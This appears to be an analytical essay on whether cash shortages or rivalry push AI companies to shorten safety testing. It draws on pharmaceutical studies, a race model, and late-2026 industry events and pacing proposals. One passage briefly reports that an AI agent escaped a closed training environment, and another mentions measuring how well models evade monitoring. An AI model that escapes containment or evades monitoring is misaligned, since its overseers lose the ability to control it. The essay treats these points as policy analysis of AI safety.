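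For AI companies, it is useful to distinguish being short of money from having a deadline to get it. An investor who postpones the deadline could reduce the pressure without providing more money. A company that expects a postponement would also have less reason to rush beforehand.

### Small drug companies with too much money

Drug companies test a new medicine on people in three phases. Phase I is a small safety trial, Phase II also looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III may involve thousands of patients. Each phase costs more than the last, so managers repeatedly have to decide whether to continue.

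In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared established companies with early-stage firms, which had not yet brought a drug to market and typically had only one or two in development.

| Outcome | Established companies | All early-stage firms | Early-stage firms with large cash reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
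| Drugs that moved from Phase I to Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
| Phase II patients whose tumors shrank | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Phase II drugs that moved to Phase III | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |

Early-stage firms took more drugs forward, and those drugs performed worse. This pattern was strongest among the firms with the most cash, and only one of their 31 Phase II drugs reached Phase III. If a shortage of money were the main cause of bad decisions, the pattern should have been strongest among the firms with the least cash.

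Guedj and Scharfstein argued that managers with a single drug are reluctant to give it up, because they could lose their jobs or find that their specialized knowledge is worth little elsewhere. Such managers continue whenever

p × X − I + b ≥ A.

Here p is the chance of success in the Phase II trial, X is the value of the drug if the trial succeeds, I is the cost of the trial, and A is what the firm would get by stopping and selling the compound. The term b is what the managers personally gain by continuing. A manager who cared only about the firm's value would leave b out.

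Suppose the trial costs $24 million, and the drug has a 10% chance of being worth $150 million. The drug is worth $15 million on average, so continuing loses $9 million, and the firm would do better to sell the compound for $1 million. If the managers value keeping the project alive at $12 million, they will want to continue anyway. With $20 million in the bank, they need only $4 million from new investors, who can expect to recover it from a drug worth $15 million. With $5 million in the bank, they need $19 million, which no sensible investor would provide, so the lack of cash forces them to make the right decision and sell.

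Firms don't receive cash at random, and some probably raised it because they had already decided to run a Phase II trial. That could explain why they took more drugs forward, but not why the drugs did so badly. More importantly, firms in Phase II were still testing these drugs and not yet selling them to the public, so the study provides little evidence about whether rich firms would release an unsafe product.

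Other evidence from the industry also suggests that a shortage of money tends to stop projects. *Real Effects of Equity Markets on Innovation* shows that firms suspended drugs mostly in the early stages, when investors know least about a drug's prospects. In 2009, for example, Marshall Edwards abandoned its cancer drug phenoxodiol because it had trouble raising more money.

Whether the next step uses cash or brings it in explains the difference from the other industries. A firm short of money can't afford a Phase II trial, but an AI company in the same position has a reason to release a finished model early, because the release brings in cash. That company could therefore delay training its next model and hurry to release the one it has.

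The reluctance to abandon a project may apply more directly to AI companies. A start-up with one model could find reasons to dismiss bad test results however much money it had, and more funding would let it persist for longer. A company with several models in development can more easily drop one of them. OpenAI, for example, planned to launch an older version of GPT-4o if the tests went badly.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

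In the studies of deadlines, the pressure is on the officials who review the product rather than on the firm that makes it. Under a 1992 law, drug makers help fund the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through fees, and the agency has to meet deadlines for its decisions. Each application has its own deadline, so researchers can compare drugs that the FDA approved just before their deadlines with drugs it approved at other times.

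Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008 that the US Food and Drug Administration approved many drugs just before its review deadlines (Harvard News Office, 2008). In their study, 14% of the 97 drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 others, according to the trade publication MM+M.

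The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA deputy director, called the difference between the two sets of data "considerable", according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter then acknowledged mistakes but said the FDA's records also contained errors. In the corrected data, 88 drugs approved near the deadline had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety*.

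The correction hardly changed the percentage, but these figures represent few drugs. In the original figures, 14% of 97 is about 14 drugs and 3% of 216 is about six, so moving a few troublesome drugs from one group to the other would change the result considerably. The drugs may also have differed from the start, because applications that raise difficult safety questions take longer to review and are more likely to come close to their deadlines.

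Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) used more data and again found that approvals before a deadline led to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this analysis also contained clear errors and left out obvious factors that could explain the result. The dispute makes the 2008 figures a weak basis for estimating how much harm a deadline does.

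Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoided part of this dispute by studying dates that no law had set. They collected approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, and found that 18.64% fell in December, compared with an average of about 7.4% in each of the other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States, and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries. Each holiday had this effect only where people widely celebrate it.

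Drugs approved in these busy periods had significantly more reported side effects, including hospitalizations and deaths. Cohen and colleagues concluded that officials were trying to finish pending reviews before a break. The December drugs were no more novel than others, and companies did not seem to time their applications for when reviewers would be busy. In years when an agency had approved few drugs by the autumn, its December surge in approvals was larger and the side effects were worse.

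By their rough estimate, rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The estimate counts only harm. If regulators are normally too cautious, a quicker decision also gives some patients a useful drug sooner, and the data can't show how many it helped. Reports of side effects are also an uneven measure, because a popular drug generates more of them and doctors don't report every case.

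The study is still better evidence than the earlier work that a date can affect the quality of a review when nothing formal depends on the date. An agency could choose to decide in January, so its officials are more like the staff of an AI company, where managers usually set the launch date themselves.

### How far do these findings apply to AI companies?

The measured effects are small compared with the effect in the theoretical example of a company whose funding is in doubt, where releasing early raised the risk of a catastrophe from zero to 5%. A large shortage of cash raised workplace injuries by roughly a tenth. The same proportional effect on an AI company with a 1% chance of a serious accident would raise that chance to 1.1%. If the accident did $1 trillion of harm, the increase would add $1 billion of expected harm, but it would be hard to detect in a single company's record.

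The proportion could be quite different for AI, partly because the people harmed may be outsiders rather than employees. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated that each additional injury cost the employer about $99,000 through higher wages, lost working time and other expenses. The firms let injuries rise even though they were paying for some of the damage. An AI company may pay nothing for harm to outsiders, so it could find the same cuts easier to justify. But a company that already spends little on protecting outsiders also has less to cut when money runs short.

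The studies are also better evidence about ordinary failures than about catastrophes, because injuries, recalls and airline incidents happen often enough for managers to notice when standards slip. Fatal airline accidents are rarer, and in Rose's data a typical airline had one only about once in six years. The worst AI accidents that researchers worry about have no comparable record, so managers could reduce the relevant tests for years without seeing any consequences.

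It is unclear whether OpenAI is more like the large airlines, whose accident rates did not clearly depend on profits, or the small ones. Rose suggested that large airlines may differ because they find it easier to borrow or because regulators supervise them more closely. OpenAI can raise far more money than a small airline could, so in that respect it is more like the large ones. But no agency inspects frontier models before release as closely as aviation authorities inspect aircraft. If regulation protected passengers on the large airlines, OpenAI's size gives little reason to expect similar protection.

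AI companies also have fewer and more committed investors than most of the firms in these studies. SoftBank and Amazon had good reasons to be flexible with OpenAI, which should weaken the pressure to impress investors who don't know the company. But committed investors help only if they are willing to let the company wait, and the research on covenants suggests that companies shouldn't rely on this. Banks also know their borrowers well, and their intervention still seems to have made work more dangerous.

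The deadline studies apply best to the people who test models. In May 2024, OpenAI's testers had about a week before a deadline that others had chosen, much like an FDA official in the last days of a review. An AI company has more freedom to delay than a regulator, since OpenAI could have moved the date without breaking any law, whereas the FDA had an official target to meet. But an AI company also has less reason to delay, because OpenAI stood to profit from the launch, while the FDA does not sell the drugs it approves.

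Cohen and colleagues suggested two remedies that an AI company could adopt without waiting for a law. One is to spread decisions out so that they don't pile up before a particular date. The other is to review products again if they were approved during a rush. For a model, that could mean giving testers several more weeks with it after a limited launch, before the company offers it to everyone.

The main studies of money and safety concern physical products and workplaces. Research on software quality before funding rounds and stock market listings would be a closer match for AI, because a software company can repair a product after selling it. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it within hours, which makes an early release less risky than shipping a faulty car part. It loses that option if it publishes the model for anyone to download, and a quick repair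 can't undo harm that has already happened.

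## Would the pressure remain if there were no rivals?

In the studies of metal mines and airlines, economists could sometimes separate the effects of money and competition. That is harder with AI companies, which usually face both pressures at once. OpenAI was struggling to raise money in the autumn of 2026 while Anthropic was gaining ground on it, and either fact could explain a hurried release. It helps to imagine first a company with investors but no competitors, and then one with competitors but no investors.

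### Investors without competitors

If OpenAI were the only company able to build frontier models, it would still owe payments under its computing contracts, and its investors would still expect growth. The release-or-wait example above had no competitor, yet the owners released too soon when their funding was in doubt, so a need for cash can be enough by itself to cause a premature release.

The pressure would probably be much weaker, because competitors cause part of OpenAI's shortage of cash. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion, while Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion. If Anthropic disappeared and OpenAI won all of that revenue, at a cost of 50 cents per dollar of revenue, OpenAI's loss would fall by $8.5 billion to $2.4 billion. OpenAI could also stop matching Anthropic's price cuts, and might train new models less often.

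Customers would behave differently too, because those with no alternative have to wait for a late model. The company gets their money later but doesn't lose them. In the earlier example of a company with a computing bill of $5 billion a month, a four-month delay cost $4 billion in sales of the new model, plus $2 billion if existing customers moved to a competitor. On those invented figures, two thirds of the cost of waiting would remain even if the company had no rivals.

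### Competitors without investors

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

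A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows how able anyone is, itself included, all of them choose

s = μ ÷ (e × n),

or total safety if this comes to 1 or more. To see why, suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount x. Its chance of winning rises by x ÷ μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has added x to the risk of disaster. The gain equals the cost when s has the value above.

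The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1. It includes two other versions of the model, one in which teams know their own ability and one in which they know everyone's.

| Teams | Enmity | Know nobody's ability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

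None of these teams has an investor, a lender or a bill to pay, so competition alone can make them cut safety. The formula assumes at least two teams. A lone team wins whatever it does, so it gains nothing by cutting safety and chooses s = 1.

The model also suggests that rivalry can push people to take risks even if they are too conscientious to do so over a shortage of cash. The owners in the release-or-wait example ignored the harm to outsiders, and directors who gave that harm about half weight would have waited. The teams in the race count a disaster as the worst outcome, but they still take risks because they don't want someone else to win.

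The model describes a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and the company in second place still has customers. Each launch therefore matters less than winning the race does in the model, but companies have many more occasions to cut back on safety.

Google and Meta seemed to hurry in 2025 even though they could pay for AI from their own profits, without outside investors. Governments can race too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

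### How money and rivalry feed each other

Competitors affect how easily a company can raise money. One investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI", as Landymore reported. The article doesn't explain the remark, but one likely reason is that anyone who wanted to own part of a frontier AI company could now buy Anthropic's shares and sell them the next day, which nobody can do with OpenAI's.

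The IPO also gave investors a price to compare with OpenAI's. In early December, Anthropic's market value of $1.4 trillion was about 21 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or about 31 times. At Anthropic's ratio, OpenAI would have been worth about $825 billion. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Anthropic counts its partners' sales in full, but OpenAI would still have to persuade investors that it will grow faster, and releasing a new model is one way to do that. Investors would then be pressing OpenAI to release because of a competitor.

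Talk of a race can also help a company raise money. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's S-1, the company told investors that its core plan is recursive self-improvement, using AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was preparing for its IPO while boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Investors who believe the prize is this large, and that the leader will take most of it, have a reason to pay for speed.

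Companies then spend the money they raise on competing with each other. Suppose each of two companies spends an extra 80 cents on computing for every extra dollar its competitor spends. If one of them raises and spends an extra $10 billion, the two will eventually spend an extra $50 billion between them. If each matched only 50 cents of every dollar, the total would be $20 billion. Both companies would have to fund this spending, so one company's successful funding round can leave both needing more money.

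In the race model, funding a rival can also reduce the leader's safety. When every team knows everyone's ability, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by e. With e at 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6. If investors give the second team enough money to reduce that lead to 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster doubles from 40% to 80%, even though the leader's own finances have not changed.

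### Which cause do people blame?

Many people inside the companies blame competition for the pressure. In July 2026, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. The more than 1,200 signatories cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company could slow down alone, Axios reported. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also treats competition as the main danger. Felstead accepts that companies may have some profit motive to make AI safe, but argues that a fierce race distorts how they weigh costs and benefits.

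The best argument for this view is that it explains why rich companies hurry too. It also fits most of the insiders' testimony about particular releases, although probably few of them knew what managers had told investors. Managers may also prefer an explanation that blames other companies. Altman said OpenAI helped shape the petition's language, so the wording is not entirely independent of management.

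Others see the need to earn returns for investors as a cause in its own right. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that OpenAI's founders made it a nonprofit because they thought that was the most trustworthy structure for building AGI, unlike the for-profit environment at Google. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which criticizes OpenAI's restructuring, makes a similar case. It quotes Altman saying in 2017 that OpenAI never wanted to make decisions "to benefit shareholders", and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, saying that the goal was for AGI to go well, whoever built it.

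In the race model, an organization that really held Brockman's view would have an e of 0. It would choose total safety no matter how many competitors it had, as long as it trusted them to be equally careful. Shareholders do care who wins, because they earn nothing from a competitor's success. On this view, investors create much of the rivalry by making losing expensive.

The harm to outsiders described earlier also supports this position, because it would exist even if a company had no competitors. Economists call it a market failure because prices don't reflect it. Regulation could correct this, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most measures for managing AI risks remained voluntary.

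OpenAI's history doesn't settle the question. Its nonprofit still controlled the company when it rushed the tests of GPT-4o in May 2024, which suggests that nonprofit control was not enough to remove the pressure. But the company already had outside investors, so the episode doesn't show whether an organization without them would face the same pressure.

A third view is that the two causes can't be separated in practice. Karpf comes close to this view in describing a single race "to win market share and attract investor cash". Trout's argument that AI start-ups fear falling behind because they could lose their investors also supports it. The example below shows why it may be impossible to say how much of the pressure comes from each cause. It uses invented figures for the number of weeks a company spends testing a model.

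| | No competitors | Competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Enough money of its own | 12 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Needs outside money | 10 weeks | 2 weeks |

A company that has competitors and needs money tests for two weeks, ten fewer than a company with neither problem. Removing its competitors would add eight weeks of testing, and removing its need for money would add six. These add up to 14 weeks, more than the ten it lost, because each cause makes the other worse. It is therefore correct to attribute 80% of the lost time to competition and also correct to attribute 60% to the need for money.

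But causes that interact can still differ in strength. In the table, a company with only competitors loses four weeks, and one with only investors loses two. A good enough comparison could reveal this difference, so the main difficulty is finding the right cases.

### What evidence would separate the causes?

In the most useful cases, one cause would change while the other stayed the same. The table lists three such cases and the closest example of each in late 2026.

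| Event | If money matters most | If rivalry matters most | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money becomes scarce for reasons unrelated to competitors | Companies that need money shorten their tests, and self-funded ones don't | Little change | The market fall of November |
| A competitor pauses or withdraws | Little change | The others test for longer | OpenAI's pause in September |
| A company raises a very large sum | It tests for longer | Little change | Anthropic's IPO in November |

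The market fall is the most promising of these because its cause had little to do with any AI company's products. Technology stocks fell sharply on November 5, two days after the US midterm elections. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) linked the fall to voters' rejection of data centers, and *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (Reuters, 2026) reported that investors worried the Democrats' victory would slow construction. Nvidia fell 9% and AMD 15%, and the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity, rose to a record. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and that the Nasdaq entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its recent high.

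The fall was therefore a funding shock that no competitor caused. It also affected OpenAI, which was in the middle of a funding round, more than Google, which could rely on its advertising profits. If a shortage of money shortens safety tests, OpenAI's tests should have become shorter relative to Google's in the months afterwards.

This test has several problems, though. OpenAI had already missed its fundraising goals by the start of November, so the fall only worsened an existing shortage. The election also threatened the supply of computing capacity. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the US data center capacity expected in 2028, according to Reuters. A company that expects less computing capacity may change its releases for reasons unrelated to its cash.

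It is also too early to see an effect. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 four days after the market fell, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 eight days after that, so both companies had probably done most of the work beforehand. There seems to be no public evidence that either changed a release date because of the fall. Releases in the first half of 2027 would be more informative.

OpenAI's pause is a weaker test. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). If rivalry were the main cause, Anthropic and Google could have used the time to test more thoroughly. But they could respond only if they knew about the pause and expected it to last. They might also have hurried to win customers during the pause.

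Anthropic already had plenty of cash before its IPO, so the large sum it raised may have made little difference to its decisions. OpenAI's February 2026 round might be more informative because OpenAI needed the money. In both cases, researchers should compare how long the company tested each model rather than how often it released one. New money pays for more chips, which could lead to more frequent releases even if the company tests each model for longer.

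Even with good records, there may be too few releases to detect a change in testing time. Suppose the length of a company's tests has a standard deviation of about three weeks across models, and researchers compare six models from before a shock with six from after it. Testing time would have to change by about 3.5 weeks to stand out clearly from chance, or by nearly five weeks if they also compared it with the change at a second company. OpenAI tested GPT-4o for only about a week in total, so it could not have cut that testing by either amount.

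Outsiders rarely know when a company finished a model or began testing it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and by November Anthropic had begun working with some. Such evaluators could record when managers set a release date, whether they moved it, and what reason they gave. A few of these records might reveal more than any comparison of public dates.

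### What each remedy would leave in place

The answer matters because competition and the need for cash call for different remedies. An agreement among companies to slow down reduces the danger of losing customers to a faster competitor, but it doesn't help them cover their costs. OpenAI forecasts revenue of $105 billion in 2027. Suppose an agreement kept it at the $50 billion annual rate of autumn 2026. Even if OpenAI saved 50 cents for each dollar of lost sales, its cash burn for the year would rise from $40 billion to about $67.5 billion. This is an extreme case, since companies could still sell the models the agreement allowed, but a company that needs growth might break an agreement that prevented it.

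A slowdown could also help companies financially, because each model would earn money for longer before a better one replaced it. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month after running costs. The company loses $4 billion if it has to replace the model after six months, but makes $4 billion if it can wait 14 months. Whether the savings on training would outweigh slower growth depends partly on how much of the company's computing is under take-or-pay contracts.

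Conversely, a company with patient investors could delay a release without having to impress anyone before its next funding round, but it would still lose customers to faster competitors. The patient owners in the earlier example released too soon for this reason. Patient money could even speed up the race if the company spent it on chips and others felt they had to match that spending.

### The proposals for joint limits in late 2026

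The main proposals of late 2026 dealt with rivalry. On November 23, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki had suggested industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

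A week later Altman and Brockman took up the idea. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than build it in a way that gave up human control. Under their proposal, companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind, and said its own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin noted that the proposal did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

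Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he objected that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It misses reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports his example in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.

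Kaplan also warned that companies could make their perplexity look worse without weakening their models. He said a limit would also encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to train models to behave in ways nobody intended. He proposed also tracking finished models' abilities, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, added that companies could spend the time under a limit finding better ways to train. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought a simple perplexity limit would be good, but less good than other proposals for slowing down.

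Sharing these figures also tells competitors who is ahead. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who acknowledged this but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. In the race model, learning each other's ability can lower or raise the chance of disaster. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, it falls from 56% to 42%, but if enmity is 1 and ability matters three times as much (μ = 3), it rises from 15% to 30%. Publishing the figures without agreeing on limits could therefore make the race more dangerous.

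None of these limits would directly set how long a company has to test a model before selling it. A company short of cash could still rush out a model that the limits allowed. It might have more reason to rush if it could no longer impress investors with a more powerful model.

### Would Anthropic slow down alone?

Anthropic had more money than almost any other company in late 2026, so its view on slowing down alone is informative. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it had said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. It wanted several leading companies in different countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. It did not call for one company to pause alone, because that would only change who was in the lead. Quartz (2026) reported its warning that the incentive to cheat would be "enormous", since a company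 that secretly continued could take the lead.

Amodei's September plan had three steps. Anthropic committed to the first, letting in outside evaluators, regardless of what others did. The other two require cooperation: limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, then a global agreement. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow the frontier on its own. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. But he considers a general halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

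Anthropic has plenty of money, so if a shortage of cash were the main obstacle to slowing down, it should have been unusually willing to do so alone. Its refusal suggests that rivalry matters even to a well-funded company. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Anthropic also has enormous computing contracts that depend on growth. The refusal also concerns the general pace of development, and Anthropic had already shown with Mythos Preview that it would delay a single model on its own.

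Self-interest may also explain Amodei's proposal to slow the race. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning when he made it. A limit on how fast companies may improve their models would help preserve the leader's advantage, while a fixed ceiling would let the others catch up. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry to raise its safety standards also encourages everyone else to race.

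Even companies that want to slow down together may hesitate because competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support, and Felstead proposed new legislation and official guidance to protect cooperation on safety. One form of cooperation Felstead lists, sharing computing capacity for safety tests, would also let a company short of cash run tests it might otherwise skip.
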